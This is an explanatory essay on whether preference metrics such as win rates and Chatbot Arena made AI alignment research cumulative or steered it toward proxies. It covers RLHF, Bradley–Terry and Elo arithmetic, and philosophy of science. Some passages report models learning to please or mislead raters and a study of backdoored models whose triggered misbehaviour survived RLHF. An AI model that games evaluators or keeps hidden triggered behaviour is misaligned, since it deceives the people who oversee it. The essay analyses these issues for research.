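# Whether preference metrics made AI alignment a cumulative science or a pursuit of proxies

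## What preference metrics are, and what would make a field cumulative

A preference metric is a score for an AI model built out of comparisons. A judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, the exercise repeats over hundreds or thousands of requests, and the score records how often the model's answers won. The commonest version is the win rate: the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a model's output to a baseline's, with ties usually counting as half. From 2022 to 2024 much of the research on aligning language models reported its successes this way. (Aligning a system means making it do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can easily check.)

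Researchers disagree about whether preference metrics were good for AI alignment research. Some say a shared score let groups compare results and agree on what counted as success, which alignment researchers had not managed before. Others say it turned effort toward whatever raters happen to reward. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "cumulative science" means, and both questions depend on how the scores work.

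### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Comparisons first became important to language models as a way to train them. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different task from following instructions. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. A core intuition behind the method, according to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, is that judging an answer is far easier than writing one.

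Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgments into a training signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models.

It begins with demonstrations. Contractors write good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. The OpenAI team used about 13,000 training prompts for this step.

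Then comes the reward model. Contractors look at between four and nine of the model's answers to one prompt and rank them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields many comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to take a prompt and an answer and return a single number. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity small, averaged over all pairs:

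loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. It also converts the gap between two answers' scores into the predicted share of labelers who will prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.

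The last step is optimization. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score higher. Humans judge nothing at this stage. The learned reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls it a "moving, noisy proxy". Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. To limit it, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its imitation-trained starting point. Some later methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. The term "preference optimization" covers both kinds of method.

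Researchers then used the same kind of comparison to evaluate the models. Ouyang and colleagues' main metric was how often labelers preferred a model's answers to those of a middling baseline, on prompts from customers whose data had been kept out of training. About 40 contractors produced the training data and carried out the main evaluations, with a separate group of labelers as a check. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and pick the better reply at each turn. They used the picks to rank the models and also added them to the training data. They described win rates, ratings and reward-model scores as conceptually "interchangeable". Lambert writes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that the tests of the early chat era "imitated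 RLHF training".

This is convenient, because an improvement in training shows up directly in the test. But if something reliably misleads labelers, the reward model learns to reward it, and the test then counts it as a gain. Ouyang and colleagues knew that labelers' approval was an imperfect measure even of helpfulness, since the labelers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted. Partly for this reason, they ran separate tests of truthfulness and toxicity.

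### The arithmetic of winning

Suppose judges compare a new model with a baseline on 1,000 prompts, and the new model wins 550 comparisons, ties 100 and loses 350. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (550 + 50) / 1,000, or 60%.

We can estimate how far that figure might be off by chance by giving each comparison a value of 1, ½ or 0. The average is 0.60 and the average of the squares is 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.575, so the variance is 0.575 − 0.36 = 0.215. The standard error is the square root of 0.215 / 1,000, or about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 63%. This assumes the comparisons are independent. A thousand comparisons made by ten judges on a hundred prompts contain less information than the formula implies. Even so, preference tests were ahead of much of the field in reporting uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) credits the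 public voting site Chatbot Arena with popularizing confidence intervals at a time when ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks mostly appeared without them.

A win rate doesn't show how many comparisons were ties or how much better the winning answers were. If ties count as half a win, a model that wins 200 comparisons and ties 800 scores 60%, the same as a model that wins 600 and loses 400, though most people would describe those results differently. A win rate also depends on the baseline, since 60% is a greater achievement against a strong baseline than against a weak one. This makes results hard to compare when every paper picks its own baseline.

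The usual remedy is to put all the models on one scale. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each competitor a strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between strengths. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, has the same shape in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

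If A is rated 100 points above B, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 / 1.56 is 0.64, so A has about a 64% chance of winning. A 200-point lead raises that to 76%. The 60% in the example above corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

The reward model's loss uses the same curve, with e in place of 10 and no factor of 400. One unit of reward therefore equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, the conversion factor that Bai and colleagues give. This is why they could easily convert between the reward scores they trained on and the Elo scores they reported.

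Putting models on one scale assumes that the win rate between any two of them depends only on their ratings. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 76% of the time, even if no one has compared A with C. Real preferences may not fit this pattern. Judges might prefer A to B for its detail, B to C for its tone, and C to A for its brevity, and no set of ratings can represent that circle. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) moved their leaderboard from Elo's updating method to a Bradley–Terry fit because it gave better statistical estimates. They point out that their confidence intervals can remain valid in large samples even where the Bradley–Terry form is wrong, but the ratings still can't represent circular preferences.

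### Who judges, and what stays fixed

By 2024 researchers were using three main kinds of preference test.

The oldest kind of preference metric relies on paid human raters, as at OpenAI and Anthropic. The instructions stay fixed, and the pool of raters stays roughly the same, though Bai and colleagues warned that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and that its quality probably rose. Raters also disagree a lot. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their trained labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

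Human raters are slow and expensive, so a second kind of test replaces them with a language model, called an LLM judge. It fixes the prompts, the judge and usually the opponent, so that anyone can rerun it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. The paper reported that GPT-4 as judge agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. The judge could either compare two answers or grade one alone, though strictly speaking only the comparison is a preference metric. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. They therefore ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when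 the two verdicts matched.

AlpacaEval applies the idea to single instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of 805 instructions representative of what people had typed into the demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the new model's answer is better than the baseline's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and it is exactly 50% when a model is compared with itself.

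*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark designed to have harder prompts. The team sorted 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena visitors into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and need for domain knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and sampled 500 from the rest. To test a new model, a judge model works out its own solution to each prompt, then compares the new model's answer with an older GPT-4's, in both orders. Testing one model cost about 20 dollars.

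Public voting is the third kind, and the main example is Chatbot Arena, which opened in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The blind vote, the site's control over which models are paired, and the method of turning votes into ratings stay fixed, while the prompts and voters keep changing. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) counts it an advantage that a large and changing public judges the same models over many months, because many of those models are frozen versions that stay the same as the voters change.

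These tests are not independent of one another. Dubois and colleagues treat Chatbot Arena as a "silver standard" for AlpacaEval to approximate, and Li and colleagues check Arena-Hard against Chatbot Arena's rankings. A high correlation is good evidence that the cheaper automatic test predicts Chatbot Arena's results, but agreement among preference tests cannot establish whether Chatbot Arena measures alignment. This way of measuring is still in use. According to Lambert, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, reached about 100 million dollars in annualized revenue in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies.

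### What Kuhn and Lakatos meant by progress

People who call a field cumulative, or complain that it isn't, often borrow their terms from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that most science is puzzle-solving, which he called normal science. Like someone doing a crossword, a researcher doing normal science expects the puzzle to have a solution, knows what would count as one, and assumes that any failure is their own fault and not the puzzle's. Results accumulate because researchers don't stop to reargue the foundations.

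On Kuhn's account, such work is held together less by rules than by exemplars, which are solved problems that show newcomers what a good solution looks like. Galileo worked out how a ball rolls down one slope and up another, Huygens learned to treat a pendulum as the same kind of problem, and Daniel Bernoulli then treated water flowing from a tank as a kind of pendulum. A worked result such as InstructGPT might be an exemplar in this sense. The win rate is not itself one, but would be the accepted way to tell whether the next attempt has succeeded.

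Kuhn thought that before a field has exemplars, rival schools compete and each author starts again from the foundations, as writers on optics did before Newton. Many people called alignment "pre-paradigmatic" for this reason in the years before capable language models. The systems they worried about did not exist, so there was little to experiment on. Researchers disagreed about which parts of the problem were hard and which past results counted as progress. When Ouyang and colleagues introduced their own evaluation, they wrote that the definition of alignment had "historically been a vague and confusing topic". Not everybody who used the label had Kuhn's account in mind, and some researchers went on using it after language models arrived. But the underlying complaint was reasonable, because it is hard for researchers to build on each other's work without agreeing on what success looks like.

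A shared score answers that complaint, but it doesn't guarantee that the score measures the right thing. In Kuhn's account, scientists doing normal science don't test their guiding assumptions, and they tend to set awkward results aside until there are too many to ignore. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe refined their predictions of the planets for centuries. Kuhn also warned that a paradigm can cut researchers off from socially important problems that can't be framed as puzzles. Alignment research could therefore have become cumulative and pursued a proxy at the same time.

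In 1970, partly in answer to Kuhn, Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell healthy research traditions from stagnant ones. He described a research programme as a core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by others that they revise when predictions fail. He called a programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the revisions only absorb failures after they happen. His favourite success was Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict a comet's return decades ahead. The same standard can apply to metrics. Suppose critics show that a judge favours long answers, and the designers correct for length. The correction counts as progress if the new score also predicts something the old one missed, such as how a different group of judges will rank the models, and it counts for much less if it only answers the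 criticism.

### When a score becomes a target

The worry about proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Dubois and colleagues describe how this happens to preference scores, though they don't use the name. Some surface feature of answers correlates with quality, so a judge who relies on it does well at first. Then model builders start optimizing for the score and find that they can supply the feature without the quality, and the feature stops predicting quality.

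The law describes a tendency, which is stronger in some cases than in others. Chess players try very hard to raise their Elo ratings, yet the ratings remain a decent guide to who plays better, because playing better in chess mostly means winning games. It is an open question how much of being aligned, for a language model, consists of winning comparisons.

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies the idea to machine learning. It argues that a benchmark score alone supports very little, and that each larger conclusion needs further assumptions, which researchers must state and defend with evidence. Its main example is ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. When other researchers rebuilt the test from new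 photographs collected in the same way, the programs did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking hardly changed. This generally supported the claim that programs that do better on ImageNet are better at classifying images, but not the claim that their error rates carry over to new photographs.

A win rate should be treated the same way. It measures how often particular judges preferred a model's answers on particular prompts. Claiming that similar judges would agree on similar prompts requires a decent sample, and extending that claim to other kinds of people and tasks requires new tests. Claiming that the winning model is better aligned requires an argument that the judges' approval reflects what users and developers intend. That argument is hardest to make when judges cannot check the answers the way people could check ImageNet's labels for errors by looking at the photographs.

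The dispute comes down to three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether a gain reported in one paper still held when other groups used different baselines and judges, and gave them something to build on. The second is whether models with higher win rates were also better aligned, meaning more honest and more faithful to what people wanted, in cases where raters could not easily see the difference. The third is whether the metrics drew effort away from problems that can't be detected by comparing two answers. This last question is the hardest to test because it requires some idea of what alignment researchers would have done without the metrics.

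## The case that a shared measure made alignment a cumulative science

The people building RLHF argued most directly for this view. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. They wanted to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and they thought the way to learn how was to practise on the models they already had. In this "iterative, empirical approach", researchers try to align a capable model, find out where the attempt fails, fix what they can and try again.

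Such a cycle needs a way to tell whether one attempt went better than the last. OpenAI had its labelers' comparisons and also paying customers, who built its models into their own software. It called this commercial service a "rich feedback loop" because the tasks were very varied and people cared enough about them to pay. On average, customers preferred InstructGPT to models that had only been pretrained.

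Some customers complained that InstructGPT was much less creative than the older models. OpenAI's team hadn't noticed this when it ran the model on public benchmarks. The complaint is the best evidence that the loop taught OpenAI something, though customers could see this fault for themselves.

OpenAI acknowledged that RLHF assumes people can judge a model's work accurately, and expected this to stop being true as the work got harder. Models might then learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear. OpenAI didn't expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI, and thought aligning its commercial models was much easier because people could easily supervise most of the tasks. It admitted that it was underinvesting in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and that the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal. These concessions leave a fairly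 modest claim that later methods will need human feedback as a component, so it is worth getting that component right, and that comparisons show whether it is improving.

### Building the basic version first

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, set out the reasoning behind this strategy in January 2023. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it on their judgments. But he expected simple versions of this method to run into serious trouble, because the consequences of an action are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He therefore had to explain why he had spent years working on the method anyway.

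His explanation starts with the order in which most fields solve problems. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical for mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in its deeper flaws. It is difficult to persuade people to work on a speculative flaw in a system nobody has built, especially when existing models have plenty of ordinary faults that need fixing. Somebody had to build the basic version before the harder problems would look real to anyone else.

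A working system also lets researchers test their theories of how it will fail. Christiano thought some arguments about how RLHF would eventually go wrong were reasonable, but that the safety community was taking weak ones too seriously. He added that much of the older alignment work was necessary only if RLHF needed an impossible amount of human feedback. Finding out that it didn't was a reason to move on from that work, and dropping an unnecessary problem can be progress too.

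Finally, proponents argue that more ambitious proposals reuse the same components. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Both involve learning a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive, which is what an RLHF team learns to do. In an early example from OpenAI's statement, its researchers trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who had these comments found 50% more flaws on average. The result held even for summaries that other people had deliberately made plausible but wrong.

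Critics replied that RLHF covers up problems, since it trains models to avoid whatever looks bad. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He thought this made realistic examples of failure easier to produce. A later experiment, which could not have been run before there were standard alignment methods to test, gives him some support. The philosopher Leonard Dung describes it in *Values in science and AI alignment research*. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. They then applied the standard methods, including RLHF, and the hidden behaviour sometimes survived all of them.

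Hubinger's team, though, tested whether the trigger still worked, which a win rate doesn't measure. Similarly, Christiano makes a good argument for building RLHF, but it supports preference metrics only insofar as builders need to know whether the basic version works. He warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment, and said each piece of research should be justified by the important failures it helps address.

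### The precedent of the common task

The more general argument is that AI research had been in the same position before, and a shared score got it out. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, describe the field from 1956 to 1987 as competing theories of intelligence with no common standard for settling disputes. Researchers promised a great deal. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the period ended in disappointment and funding cuts, and officials at DARPA, the American defence research agency that had funded much of the work, wondered how to tell whether anyone was making progress.

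In the late 1980s DARPA settled on what people now call the common task framework, or common task method. Every group works on the same narrowly defined problem with the same public data, and the organizers score the results on data the groups haven't seen. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, takes the name from Mark Liberman, who used it for conventions he dated to the 1970s. Bill Highleyman had laid out many of the principles in 1959, in a thesis on handwriting recognition, and sent his dataset to other researchers by post. DARPA added enough money and authority to make the practice normal. Around the same time, according to Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student named David Aha put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and ranking algorithms on shared test data became core to applied machine learning for decades.

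The parallel with alignment is close. AI researchers never agreed on what intelligence was, but they agreed on some tasks, which was enough to make one group's results meaningful to another. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the field's recent concentration on ever-larger deep learning models to this agreement on tasks. They think it brought great achievements but also held AI back on problems such as explainability. On the optimistic reading, alignment researchers could likewise leave the definition of alignment unsettled and compare models on whether people preferred their answers.

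ImageNet, a shared image-classification test, shows how a common measure can help an unfashionable idea gain acceptance. Neural networks had lost ground to other methods in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors on ImageNet by about 11 percentage points, and its designers didn't first have to convince anybody that they had the right theory of vision. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers adopted several now-standard techniques because they improved ImageNet scores.

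Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, connects this to the philosopher Michael Strevens's 2020 argument that modern science depends on an "iron rule." Under this rule, scientists may believe a theory for any reason, but only empirical tests count when they argue about it officially. In Hardt's version, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a new machine learning method has to beat the best existing score on a relevant benchmark. Hardt's department makes a similar point on its page *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which describes a field where "anything goes," moderated by the benchmark.

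The analogy is useful but loose. Strevens had in mind tests of hypotheses, whereas Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, note that researchers don't collect datasets to test any specific hypothesis. A benchmark can show which model does better without showing why. A test ends an argument only if both sides accept that it is relevant. Two researchers can use a win rate to settle which training method will appeal more to judges, but they may accept that same win rate and still disagree about whether a model is honest when nobody can check.

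### Why rankings travel better than scores

In his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, which introduces his 2025 book of the same name, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He doesn't think they worked because someone designed them well. Under statistical theory, researchers should have locked the test data away, but they put it online and competed on it for years. In theory, this should have produced models that were good at the test and little else.

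Hardt argues that benchmarks remained useful because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores don't. Models that do well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, mostly rank in the same order on ImageNet. Researchers then built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping it the same size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same. A harder set of pictures can lower every model's accuracy without changing which model is best. Hardt concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

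A win rate is already a comparison between models, which helps the case for preference metrics. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, switching to a stronger baseline lowers every model's win rate but leaves their order unchanged. Two papers with different baselines might then rank models the same way even though their percentages can't be compared.

Whether Hardt's argument applies to preference tests depends on how closely they resemble the benchmarks he studied. Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of a benchmark: a defined problem, data split into training and test sets, a metric and a public ranking. The table compares ImageNet with two of the preference tests.

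| | ImageNet | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | name the object in a photograph | answer an instruction | answer whatever a visitor asks |
| Training data | the same for everyone | each developer's own | each developer's own |
| Test items | fixed | 805 fixed instructions | new prompts all the time |
| What decides the score | labels written in advance | a language model's comparison with a baseline | visitors' votes |
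| Public ranking | yes | yes | yes |

The row on training data matters because a common task is supposed to isolate the method. When everyone trains on the same pictures, a better score points to a better algorithm, but when each developer uses its own data, the improvement might come from the data, the method, or training on similar questions. Hardt sees this as a general problem with language models, since nobody outside a company knows what data its model was trained on. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test, which outsiders can't easily do with a commercial model. Fresh prompts protect Chatbot Arena against memorized answers, though developers can still train their models on the kinds of questions its visitors tend to ask.

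Hardt also warns that adding a few weak models to a ranking that combines many tasks can change the order at the top. A win rate against a fixed baseline avoids this, because each model's score depends only on its own comparisons with that baseline. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, however, if preferences are circular, adding a weak model that one leader beats unusually often can raise that leader's rating above a rival's.

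The biggest gap is that preference tests have no answer key. ImageNet's labels are imperfect, and by one estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, about 20% of the images have more than one plausible label. But people could correct the labels by looking at the pictures, and when experts supplied fuller ones, the differences between models turned out smaller than the original scores suggested. A preference test records only a judge's choice. If a second judge chooses differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may simply like different things.

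Lotfi and colleagues make this their main reason for doubting that benchmark culture suits alignment. Whether a machine can do a task, they say, has an answer that doesn't depend on who evaluates it, while people have to work out the criteria for being aligned by deliberation. I think they overstate the contrast in the easiest cases — 

someone who asks for a friendlier version of an email is the best authority on whether the new version will do. For requests like that, the user's choice is close to being the answer key. That was OpenAI's situation in 2022, by its own account, because most of its customers' tasks were easy for people to supervise. The trouble starts with answers that users can't check.

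Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this. Hardt notes that such judges are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct a judge's verdicts using a few human labels, but when the model being evaluated is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

### A proof that only win rates will do

The argument from benchmarks relies on analogy. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) offer a firmer argument, though it came after the years in dispute. They thought that training on preferences lacked the settled foundations of older problems such as classification, so they asked which ways of scoring a model are faithful to preference data if those are the only data available.

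Zhang and Ranganath consider a distribution of prompts, the model's answers, an opponent's answers, and the probability that the judge prefers one given answer to another. A scoring rule turns these into a single number, and they require it to meet two conditions.

Preference-consistency applies to the simplest test, in which there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each have one fixed answer. It requires the score to go up whenever the judge becomes more likely to prefer the model's answer. Without this requirement, a model could score well by giving only answers that the judge dislikes.

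Prevalence-consistency requires a model's score to weight each answer by how often the model gives it. If a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times the score for A plus 0.3 times the score for B. The same rule applies to prompts and to opponents' answers. Without it, the score could depend heavily on answers the model almost never gives, or on prompts that rarely appear in the test.

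These two requirements leave very little freedom. Any test is a mixture of the simplest tests, so once we know the scores for those, averaging gives us the rest:

score = average of h( P(judge prefers the model's answer to the opponent's) )

The score is an average over prompts and both sides' answers, weighted by how often they occur. The function h can be any strictly increasing function, and if it leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and that A beats the opponent 60% of the time and B beats it 20% of the time. The win rate is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

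The result rules out some measures that researchers were using. One is ranking accuracy, which checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the preferred answer in each stored pair. A model can score well on this while rarely producing either answer, which violates prevalence-consistency.

The choice of h can change which model ranks higher. Suppose half of one model's answers beat the baseline 95% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, while all of a second model's answers beat it 50% of the time. The first model has the higher win rate, 52.5% against 50%. But if h is the logarithm, which penalizes very low probabilities heavily, the second model scores higher, at −0.69 against −1.18. A developer who worries about occasional terrible answers might reasonably prefer the logarithm, and the theorem allows either choice. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley–Terry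 assumption the best possible model is the same for every h and every opponent, but real models fall short of it, so their ranking can still depend on h.

They then sort training methods by whether they aim at a score of this kind. RLHF does, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on stored comparisons without a separate reward model, does not, and its loss can improve while the win rate falls. This could happen if training taught the model to rank two stored answers correctly but also made it more likely to produce a worse answer that wasn't in the data. Developers therefore have a reason to choose between saved versions of a DPO model by win rate rather than loss.

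A simpler method is to imitate the winning answers, and here the mathematics gives an exact limit. If both answers in each pair come from the original model, then perfect imitation of the winners achieves

win rate over the original model = 0.5 + 2 × (variance of the answers' average chances of winning)

with the variance taken for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Take a model that gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time, where the good one always beats the bad one and identical answers split evenly. Against a random answer from the same model, the good answer wins 75% of the time and the bad one 25%. The variance is 0.0625, so imitation reaches a win rate of 62.5%. A model that always gave the good answer would reach 75%. Imitation also gains nothing at all if the judge likes all of the original model's answers equally.

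In theory, then, RLHF should do best, followed by DPO and then imitation. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with a small language model, Pythia-2.8b, on two public preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a judge model and used it both to relabel all the comparisons and to measure win rates, so they knew exactly what the "true" preferences were. RLHF did substantially worse than the theory predicted. It did even worse when they replaced its learned reward model with the judge, so errors in the reward model couldn't be the explanation.

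Zhang and Ranganath then varied the objective itself, trying three versions of h, four strengths of penalty and three ways of estimating preferences. Win rates over the starting model ranged from about 34% to 70%, and no version of h was consistently best. The win rate was associated much more clearly with how far training reduced its loss (p-value about 0.00008) than with the strength of the penalty (0.13) or the way of estimating preferences (0.97). A p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none. They conclude that success in optimization matters more than the choice of objective, and they recommend, among other things, repeating the training from different random starting points.

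Some link between loss and win rate is unsurprising, since these losses consist of an estimated win rate and a penalty. The small effect of the choice of objective is more informative, although the experiments used one small model and one training algorithm. If this finding holds for larger models, much of the effort put into inventing new objectives might have been more useful for making the existing ones train reliably. A field can learn this kind of thing only when it evaluates its methods with a shared measure.

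The theorem doesn't establish that win rates measure alignment. Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to evaluation "based on preference data alone", and they take the judge's preferences as given. If a judge likes confident mistakes, every score that satisfies the theorem's two requirements will reward them. Developers also have other evidence, such as checks of answers against known facts, and the theorem is no reason to ignore it.

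### Whether this was a standard in Kuhn's sense

Alignment was more or less a cumulative science for researchers who trained models to follow instructions. They had an exemplar in InstructGPT. They had puzzles they expected to solve, such as getting the same improvement without a separate reward model, and they agreed on how to check a solution. Kuhn thought that a community of a hundred scientists, or even fewer, could share a paradigm, so these researchers could share one even though many others in alignment worked differently. Lotfi and colleagues, who criticize benchmark culture, describe benchmarks and leaderboards as "normal science with the friction removed".

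*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts benchmarking with the "organic" evaluation of most sciences, where consensus emerges gradually through peer review and citation and reflects several values at once. Benchmarking is faster because researchers can agree on a score before they agree on much else, but they may later discover that they never agreed on the score's purpose.

Dung gives the most direct argument that alignment research was no longer pre-paradigmatic. He thinks at least some strands of the empirical work are "sufficiently unified and distinctive" for philosophers of science to study. His examples build on one another. Constitutional AI followed RLHF and has a model criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles, then help supply the feedback for training. Other researchers used human feedback in pretraining or tested whether a weaker model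 could supervise a stronger one. But these projects mostly have techniques in common, and not all of them used preference comparisons to measure success. Dung's examples are therefore better evidence that alignment research was becoming cumulative than that win rates were the cause.

He claims only that this shared work makes cumulative progress possible, not that it has happened, and he finds it unclear whether alignment research has a single subject matter. He also argues that claims about alignment contain value judgments. For example, someone might think that long, nuanced answers are more helpful than users rate them, because they reward the effort of reading them. By that standard, RLHF would work less well than its results suggest, even though nobody disputes the data.

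Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to defend progress without settled concepts. He distinguishes three kinds of rigor: conceptual (clear ideas), epistemic (scientific understanding), and operational (building systems that reliably meet defined standards of performance). Aircraft engineers get their operational rigor from well-understood theory, but in deep learning, he argues, operational rigor takes the place of theory. Researchers use the same metrics to test systems and to improve them, so they can make rapid progress without knowing why their methods work. The win rate and OpenAI's 2022 plan both fit this description very well.

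Nguyen makes an exception for alignment, though. A benchmark can show intelligence because intelligence is a matter of what a system can do. Alignment also concerns what a system must not do, such as help someone design a biological weapon, even in conditions unlike those of its training. He thinks this requires understanding whether the system has adopted the goals its developers intended, which good benchmark performance alone cannot establish.

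## The case that the measure turned research toward pleasing raters

In August 2022, OpenAI set out its plan to align models by trial and error. That same month, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that such a plan would probably fail. He agreed that trial and error works in most technical fields, but said it works because engineers can see what went wrong. He thought RLHF makes the remaining faults harder to see.

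Wentworth called RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment proposals. He compared it to a software executive who, worried about bugs, pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also learn that a program that fails silently produces no error messages, and customers gradually run into more faults that the dashboard doesn't show. Nobody has to plan this, because the executive rewards whatever lowers the count. In the same way, Wentworth argued, RLHF removes the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they systematically overlook, even in models too weak to deceive anyone on purpose.

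That claim is too strong. A method that fixes nine faults and hides a tenth might leave users better or worse off, depending on the tenth, and Wentworth offered analogies rather than measurements. Training against any test of visible behaviour creates a similar pressure. But his example fits preference metrics uncomfortably well, since OpenAI and Anthropic used raters' comparisons both to train their models and to grade them.

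### Three separate complaints

Critics make three complaints about preference metrics, often without distinguishing them. The first is that the score never measured alignment. The second is that it did, at least roughly, until developers optimized for it. The third is that, whatever the score measured, it determined which problems researchers worked on.

A hospital thermometer illustrates three separate problems with a measure. It can't detect a broken leg, however carefully the staff use it. If nurses give patients aspirin before every reading, it can miss fevers it would otherwise detect. And if a health ministry ranks hospitals by their patients' temperatures, the hospitals may hire fever specialists and neglect fractures, even if every reading is accurate.

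The first two complaints are that win rates lost their connection with alignment and that they never had one. Both can be true, but only of different qualities. Perhaps win rates tracked helpfulness until developers optimized for them, and never tracked whether a model behaves the same way when unobserved. The complaint about attention doesn't depend on either. Even a perfect measure of helpfulness that stayed accurate under optimization could have drawn researchers away from studying deception, while a worthless score does little damage if researchers ignore it.

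The complaints also call for different remedies. If win rates never measured alignment, researchers need another test. If optimizing for win rates made them unreliable, it might be enough to keep some judges and prompts out of training. But if the problem is that win rates draw too much attention, a better win rate could make it worse, because a more trustworthy score attracts more people.

### What raters can't judge

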